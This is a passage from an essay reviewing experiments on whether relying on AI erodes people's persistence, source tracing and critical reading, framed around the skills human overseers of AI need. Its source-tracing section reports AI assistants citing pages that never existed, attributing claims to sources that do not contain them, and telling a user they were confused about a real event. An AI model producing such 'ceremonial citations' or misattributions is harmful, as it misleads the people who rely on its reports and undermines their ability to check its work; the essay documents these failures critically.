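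People got help by clicking a button, not through conversation. With each click, a simulated AI revealed the position of one object, chosen at random, and it was always correct. Each click deducted 0.1 of a point in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no button. Wu and colleagues set the deduction at random, so they could compare groups that differed only in how tempting the help was.

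People with the cheaper help asked for it about twice as often as people with the more expensive help, an average of 6.7 times compared with 3.3, but there were so few people that the difference could be chance. In the final period, all three groups placed objects equally accurately. People who had had the cheaper help took about 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had any help and 87 for people who had had the more expensive help.

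When correct answers earned money, people who had grown used to cheap help kept working until they got the puzzle right. They seem to have gained less speed than the others, which is a matter of ability, but these figures show no sign that they gave up more easily. Liu and colleagues found a different pattern. Pay may not explain the difference, because the puzzles, the people and the kind of help also differed, but it is the obvious thing to vary next.

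Wu and colleagues focused mainly on what people did while help was available. They measured the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help, and counted anyone who never asked as having worked alone the whole time. They then used accuracy and speed to estimate how much each person's underlying skill had changed.

People who did more of the work alone improved more. The number of times they asked for help had virtually no relationship with improvement once Wu and colleagues allowed for initial skill. A person who struggles with a puzzle for two minutes and then asks for help four times may learn more than one who asks once straight away.

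This result agrees with what the hint-seekers did in the fractions experiment, but it is weak. One extra minute of solo work out of 20 went with 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The estimate only just excluded zero, and no longer did so when Wu and colleagues accounted for each person's group. Nobody assigned people to think longer before asking, and those who enjoy puzzles probably do that anyway and also learn more.

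Wu and colleagues also used people's scores from the middle period to predict how they would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for everyone else. This is the more important finding for anyone who manages overseers, because a manager who judges staff by the work they do with an AI may be overrating how well they could check that work without it.

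There is some evidence of lower effort outside the laboratory. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these students used AI in their own way and for their own reasons. But they may have been giving the problems to a chatbot without reading them, in which case the findings would be evidence of copying and would tell us very little about whether the students could still persist when they had to.

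### Brain recordings and "cognitive debt"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study in this area, but it offers the weakest evidence. In the four-month study, 54 people wrote short essays while wearing electrodes on their scalps. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third wrote unaided. Each person stayed in the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

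Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the small changes in voltage that large numbers of brain cells produce together. Kosmyna and colleagues looked at connectivity, a statistical relationship between the signals at two electrodes. If activity at one electrode helps predict activity at another a moment later, they count the two as coupled. Researchers calculate connectivity separately for slower and faster rhythms, such as theta, alpha and beta.

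Connectivity was strongest overall in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. Within each group, the essays resembled one another in phrasing and in the names and topics they mentioned. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and, minutes after finishing, had more trouble than the others quoting a sentence from them.

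These findings are unsurprising, and most are probably true. People who paste in a chatbot's paragraphs haven't composed them, so they have less to remember and less reason to call the essay theirs. Their brains were also doing a different task, so lower brain activity doesn't show that they were losing the ability to write unaided.

"Cognitive debt" implies that people who let AI do the work are later less able to think for themselves when they have to. Only the fourth session could test that. In that session, the former ChatGPT users showed weaker alpha and beta connectivity while writing unaided, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of under-engagement.

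However, those people had not written an unaided essay earlier in the study, so there was no earlier recording to compare with this one. The people who had written unaided from the start had three sessions of practice at it. As with the fractions, that practice could explain the difference between the groups.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) identify other problems with the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that it needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, but the 18 people in the crucial session were too few by any standard. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for running so many. With that many tests, some differences will appear by chance.

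The brain results are also more mixed than the summary suggests. ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than search-engine users in some rhythms and, by one count, more connections in the beta range than the unaided writers. Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker connectivity need not mean less thought, because it could also reflect a change of strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation.

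Their most damaging point is that the paper contradicts itself about the quotations. According to the results of the fourth session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided quoted their essays *more* accurately than those who had switched the other way, but the discussion gives the opposite result. A reader therefore can't tell which group did better on one of the session's few measures of what people could do, rather than of their brain activity.

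The search-engine group also does not fit the idea of a debt that grows with the amount of help. Its members relied on an outside tool, yet they could quote their essays as well as people who had used none.

Some of the criticism is about the setting. In Jones (2025), *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the researcher Makransky calls the paper interesting but says that students in the real world "would and should interact with AI in a different way". Stanković and colleagues report that participants also complained of being short of time, which may have led them to rely on ChatGPT more than they otherwise would. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, published in a Brazilian journal, argues that the problems are conceptual as well as technical.

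Kosmyna's team has been fairly open about much of this. The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the work preliminary, asks readers to treat the conclusions with caution, and notes that the findings may not apply to other tasks. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Stanković and colleagues and no replication. Until the study is replicated, it is decent evidence that people engage less with an essay while ChatGPT is writing it, but hardly any evidence that they think less well afterwards.

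### When the AI is wrong

All of these experiments test how people manage without an AI. This makes them a little remote from oversight, because an overseer usually has the AI in front of her and has to reason independently of it. In the experiments on fractions and puzzles, the help was also always correct, so people who stopped checking it lost nothing.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

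Shaw and Nave let people consult a chatbot and controlled whether it gave the right answer. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Compared with people working without it, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Kyle Orland reports in Ars Technica that people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning about 73% of the time and overruled it about 20%.

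Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave's larger theory adds a System 3, which is reasoning that happens outside the head, in a machine. The results don't depend on the theory, and the older term automation bias covers much of the same behaviour.

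The 15-point drop is the most interesting number for premise 4 because it means that some people got a problem wrong with the chatbot that they would have solved without it. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of suspicion than a loss of skill, so the experiments can't show that reasoning weakens through disuse. They do show how an overseer who can reason well may fail to do so.

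These people were not obviously being foolish. If an AI adds 25 points when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, people gain on average as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would gain about 23 points on average, so most users would be sensible to accept that trade-off. But an overseer can't judge herself by the average, because her job is to catch the 5% of answers that are wrong, and on those questions she would do better without seeing the AI's answer.

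Shaw and Nave also tested the effects of time pressure and of rewards for accuracy. Both changed how well people did overall, but Shaw and Nave report that a faulty AI lowered accuracy under all conditions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly reports that the effect in its title held even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. Pay may get people to keep working on a puzzle, as it perhaps did in Wu and colleagues' study, without making them doubt an answer they already have.

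That could be because they don't feel any doubt. A blog post, adipod's *Cognitive Surrender*, reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were 12 percentage points more confident when they deferred to the AI, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Persistence depends on sensing that the problem isn't finished. The official who stops at the fourth sum because it is tedious knows that four are left, but someone who has accepted a fluent answer may think there is nothing more to do.

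People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, as were those with lower scores for fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on persuasion, where low need for cognition was among the traits most clearly linked to being persuaded. An organisation choosing people to check an AI's work might therefore learn something from whether candidates choose to work on hard problems in their free time.

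## Source tracing: following a claim to its origin

Source tracing has four steps:

1. Notice that the claim needs a source.
2. Find the source.
3. Judge whether the source is any good.
4. Check that the source supports the claim.

People can manage some of these and fail at others. In 2010 the Washington Post reported that a Virginia school history textbook said thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The author had done her research online, and one of her sources was the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that exists to honour Confederate soldiers. She knew she needed a source and found one, but misjudged its reliability.

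### Leaving the page

Wineburg and McGrew (2017) tell that story in *Lateral Reading* before describing their own study of how people judge what they find online. They watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University work through tasks on live websites. Everyone thought aloud and could leave a site to search elsewhere.

In one task, people compared two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of pupils as especially at risk, although several studies had found that gay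 pupils are bullied more than others. Its site had an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children".

Wineburg and McGrew gave each person's conclusion about each site a score from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific, correct and justified).

| Average score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The College's site | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's site | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

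Every fact-checker thought the Academy more reliable. Historians often said both were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and looked for signs of quality there. The fact-checkers did what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, which means leaving a page after a quick look and opening new tabs to see what others say about it. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. He read on Wikipedia that the group had formed in protest against the Academy, and more than a minute passed before he returned to the article.

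The historians' scores fit poorly with premise 2. Historians judge documents for a living and have read closely for decades, but they did far worse on this task than the fact-checkers, who were younger and mostly had only a bachelor's degree. Decades of close reading apparently don't teach people to leave the page. This fits the Vai results, in which people got better at what they practised and not much else.

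The students' scores matter for premise 4 because chatbots did not yet exist and so could not have caused these students to lose the skill. Wineburg and McGrew cite an earlier study in which researchers watched more than a hundred college students search online. Most of the students trusted a site more the higher Google ranked it.

The study was small, and it tested fact-checkers on a task very close to their own job. The historians might have done better than the fact-checkers if the task had been to evaluate old letters. But an official deciding whether to believe a think tank's website faces much the same task as the fact-checkers in the study.

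### What a composed answer does to each step

A user working from a list of search results has to do all four steps. A chatbot states the claim itself and often cites a source, which makes some steps easier and others harder.

Conversational AI makes it harder to notice which claims need checking, because a reply tends to sound equally sure of everything in it. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, broadcasters in Finland and Portugal asked Google's Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A user who is told they are confused may not think there is anything to look up.

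A chatbot can make a source almost effortless to find by linking to it in the answer. But some links in the EBU's study led to pages that had never existed, including pages supposedly on the broadcasters' own websites. Other links led to real pages that the answer didn't use. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity, an AI search service, listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The other six included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012 and one on first-class train seats.

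To judge a source, readers need to know what it is. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of AI in public health, participants said their usual ways of checking an author or a reference no longer worked with AI answers. "At least with Google, I can verify the source", one of them said. This complaint applies less to chatbots that give links, because users can look up those sites just as the fact-checker looked up the College. But the reply gives them little reason to do so. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that the assistants presented personal blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations, with no sign that some were more credible. One answer about Chinese exports cited an eBay listing, and another about Tesla drew on a satirical column without labelling it as satire.

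Checking a claim takes about as much work as before, since somebody still has to open the source and read it. A citation can make it look as though somebody has already read the source. The Yle journalists called the worst cases "ceremonial citations", references that give an impression of research but don't support the claims.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

In the same study, the German broadcaster ARD asked Perplexity whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Perplexity replied that *Tagesschau*, ARD's main news programme, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", and cited *Tagesschau*. ARD's journalists checked the cited source and found no such description.

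Suppose an official preparing a briefing on Hungary gets this reply. He notices that the claim needs a source, because it reports what a particular news organisation says, and he finds it with one click. He doesn't know *Tagesschau*, so he reads laterally and learns that it is a long-established public news programme with a good reputation. He has been more careful than most people would be, but the sentence he puts in his briefing is wrong.

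Lateral reading couldn't have helped him, because it tests whether a source is trustworthy, and this one is. To find the problem, he had to read the source itself, in German or in translation, with the exact claim in mind. A page that criticised Orbán's treatment of the courts might seem to support the claim, but it would not show that *Tagesschau* called Orbán's rule authoritarian.

The reply is wrong about who used the description and where, though the description may well be fair and *Tagesschau* may have used it elsewhere. The error matters to the official because he is citing a German public broadcaster as having taken a position on another country's government.

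The fabricated references in Deloitte's report were easier to catch, because a search for a paper that doesn't exist finds nothing, and a computer could do that search. A real citation to a reputable source passes the same test, so as AI systems invent fewer references, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that someone can find only by reading.

### How often the citations hold up

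For the EBU's study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions. They used the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers, meaning a source that didn't support the claim, a false or uncheckable statement about where information came from, or no source at all.

Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. At that rate, someone who asked ten questions would still have about an 86% chance of getting at least one badly sourced answer, if the failures were independent.

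The wording of the journalists' questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" without linking to anything from RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. The EBU suspects that the instruction prompted this, and few ordinary users would give one. The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting was being misquoted, and the EBU wants regulators to act on the results. These caveats don't account for links to pages that don't exist.

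The figures are also old. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. There doesn't seem to have been another round. When the EBU called for stronger rules in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results. Today's error rate is probably lower than it was in mid-2025, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

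*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a more favourable test, in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six AI models with web search about the daily news. The models generally answered accurately, and their errors usually came from retrieving unhelpful articles. A wrong answer might still match the article it cited, so an overseer who checked only for that match could miss the error. She would need to read laterally, checking whether there was a better article.

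### How often people look

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides the best record of what people do with citations. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025 and examined 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary above the results. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages.

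They also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google produced them for 53% of searches of ten words or more but 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may only want the answer. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen something different in March.

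Surveys give much higher figures, partly because they rely on people to report their own behaviour. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people across six countries said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

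The most recent large survey is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from AI to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often clicked through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through", which readers would take to mean 4% of users.

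So the citation exists and is relevant, but it doesn't support what most readers would take from the sentence. People were making this mistake long before AI, and the only remedy is to open the original and check what the percentage is a percentage of.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | 1% led to a click on a source in the summary |
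| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People asked about AI search answers | A third say they consistently click |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users | A quarter say they click |
| Press Gazette | People who get news from chatbots | 42% say they always or often click |

These numbers measure a habit and don't show that anyone has lost the ability to trace a source. Most people never followed the footnotes in books either, and in Pew's data most searches *without* an AI summary also ended without a click on a result. Often there is no reason to click, for instance when the question was how long to boil an egg.

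Clicks are also a poor measure of checking. A fact-checker who ignored the links in an AI summary and ran a different search would count in Pew's figures as someone who didn't click on a source. Many people in the 2025 Reuters survey said they verified AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources, which they may not have reached through the links. But after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, people ended their browsing session, so they can't have been checking anything online at that point. The figure was 16% for pages without a summary.

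People who habitually leave source-checking to chatbots could still lose the skill over time, and young people might never learn it. Researchers could test this by giving Wineburg and McGrew's tasks to people who had relied on chatbots for a year and to similar people who hadn't, and telling both groups to check as carefully as they could. If the chatbot users still did worse, they would be less skilled at checking, not just less in the habit of doing it.

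The Reuters Institute found that when people do click through from a chatbot, they were more likely than users of search or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to want more detail. They are also unusually interested in news, so they may have been more careful than other people before they used a chatbot.

Sources can also affect how much people trust an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. People relied more on the AI's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. But they relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

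The explanations mostly made people less suspicious, which helps an overseer only when the answer is right. The contradictions helped people notice wrong answers by giving them a visible reason to doubt. That help may not last, since a more capable model will contradict itself less often, even in some cases where it is wrong. The result for sources is more encouraging, and it somewhat eases the worry that users take the mere presence of citations as proof. But a source can expose a wrong answer only if it contains the right information and somebody reads it.

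### Learning from links and learning from summaries

If an AI finds and combines the sources, its user gets less practice at doing so. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 people, on what else the user might miss. Participants looked up a practical topic using either web links or an AI summary, then wrote advice for a friend.

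In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT. The two tools would have given them different information, which could have caused any difference in the advice. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed this problem by giving everyone the same facts. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that each person could type one query and then received those facts either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on how to live more healthily, kept the company the same by comparing ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries.

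Melumad and Yun concluded from several indirect measures that people who learned from summaries ended up with shallower knowledge. The summary readers spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter, contained fewer concrete facts, and varied less from person to person, according to New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025).

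*New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that 1,501 independent raters who didn't know how the writers had learned found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The second experiment is the important one here because the facts were the same and only the work of putting them together differed. That work resembles comparing two accounts of the same thing, one of the practices that seem to build the capacities in premise 2. The summary readers at least seemed to realise that they had learned less.

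But a short note to an imaginary friend is a rough measure of what someone knows. A person can understand vegetable gardens quite well without wanting to write three paragraphs about them. Hedrih points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, but the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to people personally. Most sources also roughly agree about gardening and healthy living. Participants didn't have to spot a false claim or choose between a good source and a bad one, so the experiments show less practice at combining sources but provide little evidence about the ability to check them.

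Adding links to the summaries didn't help much. In one experiment, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four opened any links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used web search. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who wasn't involved, told the magazine that people could get some of the benefits of a web search by following the links or checking the facts, but they don't naturally use the tools that well.

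### When AI makes tracing easier

AI search can also find sources a person would never have found. Someone who doesn't know the technical name for a problem can describe it in ordinary words and get a paper that uses the technical name throughout. In *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey of 435 students in Saudi Arabia, 67% said AI models had introduced them to new study resources and references. The survey didn't establish how good those references were. In the browsing records that Gholami and colleagues studied, people also visited more websites after they adopted a chatbot.

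The sources AI offers aren't necessarily worse than the ones people would find themselves. In Pew's data, 6% of the links in Google's AI summaries went to US government websites, compared with 2% of ordinary search results, and news sites made up 5% of both.

A chatbot can also help with judging sources. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news say they ask the chatbot how reliable a source is, which is close to lateral reading. The fact-checker who looked up the American College of Pediatricians relied on a Wikipedia entry written by strangers. A chatbot with web search would probably have told him much the same thing just as quickly, and the students who trusted the College's logo would have done better to ask one.

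AI may save the most time in checking. The official with the Orbán claim could give a chatbot the *Tagesschau* page and ask for the exact sentence that describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian, in German and in translation. If the chatbot produces one, he can search the page for the German words and check the surrounding text. Even though he can't read German, he would find out in under a minute if the words aren't there.

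He needs to look for the sentence himself. The EBU's journalists found altered quotations as well as missing ones, and a chatbot that misread a page once may misread it again when asked to check. If he can't find the sentence, the page may still make the claim in different words that the chatbot overlooked. But a person who works this way still decides what would count as support and checks whether it is there, while the chatbot searches and translates.

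## Critical reading: finding what is wrong in a text

Opening a source helps only if the reader can tell what is wrong with it. Critical reading has two parts. Comprehension means working out what a text claims and how its claims fit together. Evaluation means judging whether the text gives good reason to believe those claims.

A reader can understand a text without evaluating it, or know how to evaluate an argument but misread it. Suppose a report recommends expanding a job-training scheme because 70% of the people who completed it found work within six months. An official could understand that reasoning yet never wonder how many of those people would have found work anyway. His colleague knows to ask that question, but she marks down a similar report for having no comparison group because she misread the table that contains one, thinking it was about people who dropped out.

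### Understanding the text

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven English secondary schools. The pupils studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each pupil studied one passage with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. For the other passage, some pupils took notes and the rest had both a notepad and the chatbot. Three days later the pupils took an unannounced test, and the researchers analysed the results of 344 of them.

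Pupils could answer some questions with facts stated in the passage. The comprehension questions were harder because pupils had to connect information from different places and infer what the passage only implied.

Pupils averaged 4.9 out of 12 on the comprehension questions when they had taken notes and 4.0 when they had used only the chatbot. That is an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, measured against the spread in the differences between pupils' two scores. For stated facts the effect was 0.44. Pupils also scored higher with notes and the chatbot together than with the chatbot alone, but only by 0.14 standard deviations for comprehension and 0.13 for facts.

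Of the pupils who had tried the chatbot and note-taking separately, though, more preferred the chatbot (42%) than notes (27%). On average, they also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Kreijkes and colleagues write in their abstract that "most" pupils preferred the AI, but the 42% figure doesn't appear until a table in the results. Outside an experiment, if pupils choose the method that feels more helpful, many will pick the one that taught them less.

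The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it does not show that the chatbot damaged comprehension. Using the chatbot may have been better than reading without any help. Note-taking is also a demanding comparison, since it makes pupils select and rephrase what they read, and they had much more experience with it than with the chatbot. The result supports premise 4 where a chatbot replaces note-taking, but it provides little evidence about pupils who would otherwise have read the page once.

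Having both tools may have helped so little because some pupils copied from the chatbot. About a quarter of those with both tools filled their notes largely with its words, and copying gives hardly any practice in summarising.

In *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning*, Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, explains the chatbot's poor results more favourably. He points out that many pupils asked about matters outside the passage, such as why America was afraid of communism, and the test did not measure what they learned that way. He also warns that pupils rushing through homework might behave differently from these pupils, who were supervised and had nothing else to do.

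Like Liu and colleagues' reading experiment, this one tested whether people could follow a text and draw inferences from it, not whether they could find its mistakes. The passages came from textbooks and had no planted errors. Only six of the 4,929 messages the pupils sent to the chatbot questioned whether it could be trusted, which hints that they rarely evaluated what it told them.

### Four weeks of real and fabricated news

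Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested evaluation. They showed people news pictures with headlines, half of them real and half generated by AI, in three sessions two weeks apart. Each session had three stages:

1. People judged four items by themselves.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
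3. They judged four new items by themselves.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. If people had misjudged an item, the chatbot used evidence to try to persuade them otherwise. They changed their minds in 81% of these conversations.

| What Rani and colleagues compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judgments with the chatbot and judgments of the same items just before | Up 21.3 points on average |
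| New items straight after using the chatbot, week 4 and week 0 | Down 15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, week 4 and week 0 | Down 6.8 points, which could be chance |

Almost all of the 15.3-point fall was on fabricated items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a fall in sensitivity than a rise in the criterion, because accuracy on real items should have risen if people had only become less suspicious.

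Rani and colleagues conclude that persuasive AI undermines "long-term independent judgment", and they cite the 15.3 points as evidence. That figure comes from judgments people made within minutes of talking to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues themselves suggest that people might have been tired by then, or still in the habit of waiting for the chatbot to tell them the answer. They also say that people seem to have recovered somewhat between sessions.

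The start-of-session judgments are a better guide to how much skill people kept, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there. The fall of 6.8 points may be a sign of such a loss, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

That range does make a large improvement unlikely. By the start of the third session, each person had had eight conversations in which a chatbot explained, with evidence, why an item was real or fake, but they were no better at telling the difference on their own. This lack of improvement is better supported than the decline, and it is the finding in the paper's title.

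Even so, the experiment had no comparison group that judged the same news without a chatbot. By the third 40-minute session, participants, who were paid a flat fee, may have been bored or happened to get fakes that were harder to spot. A comparison group would have shown how much scores fall for such reasons. Trattner (2026) makes the same objection in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* and proposes comparing people who practise with AI to people who practise alone and people who don't practise, then testing everyone on new claims a week or two later.

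Trattner gives an invented example to show why both comparisons matter. In it, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both later judge 70% of new claims correctly, while people who didn't practise judge 60% correctly. The AI users have learned something, but no more than they would have alone. If they also do much better whenever the AI is available, Trattner calls the extra accuracy "verification on loan".

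Rani and colleagues also lost 38 of their 105 participants, 28 who dropped out and 10 whom they excluded for failing attention checks. The loss can't have produced the decline by itself, because the analysis covers the same 67 people throughout. But people who complete three sessions with a chatbot may respond to it differently from those who leave, so the results may not hold for people in general.

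Each stage had only four items, so small differences look large. A fall of 15.3 percentage points is about 0.6 of an item per person, and 6.8 points is about a quarter of an item. The 15.3-point fall is too consistent across the 67 people to be explained by chance in their answers, but two or three unusually convincing fakes could account for part of it.

The set-up also didn't closely resemble oversight. Rani and colleagues had already removed the six news items that their system misjudged, so people had little need to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Much of the task also involved looking at pictures rather than judging written arguments.

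The share of participants' messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% by week 4. Eighteen of the 67 participants started out sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them something, although the group as a whole did not improve. Another participant said at the end that they had been "fairly passive" because the chatbot had checked the stories.

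When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. A good teacher might expect this pattern, but Rani and colleagues looked at 21 types of conversational move, so guiding questions may have appeared to help by chance.

### When the explanation is wrong

By 2023, researchers had noticed that a fluent explanation can leave a reader worse off than no help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some got ten Wikipedia passages, some got ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and some got no help.

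| Help | All claims judged correctly | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than chance. Those who caught its mistakes mostly noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

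Si and colleagues tried two remedies. When ChatGPT argued both for and against each claim, people were right on 56% of the claims it had misjudged, but on only 73% of those it had judged correctly. When people saw the passages alongside the explanation, their accuracy on the misjudged claims rose only to 43%, an increase that could be due to chance and that still left them below the 54% reached with passages alone. These comparisons are rough because each group had only 16 people.

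DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had 2,159 Americans judge 40 political headlines in a much larger experiment. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about the other thirteen.

Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9. Fact-checks written by people helped, mostly by making readers more willing to believe true headlines. But ChatGPT was usually unsure about true headlines, so the experiment partly tested a weak fact-checker. A current model with web search would probably leave far fewer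 headlines undecided.

Later experiments with newer models show that the danger depends on how the reader gets to the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of the participants could read the whole article, a third saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation.

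The explanations made people faster and more likely to accept an answer. The averages Irons and colleagues report imply that people with an explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with roughly 74% for people with the whole article and 81% for people with the paragraphs. People with an explanation also accepted nearly all the correct answers, so their overall accuracy was only slightly lower. The explanations mostly changed people's criterion (how readily they accepted an answer), while their sensitivity (how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones) stayed about the same.

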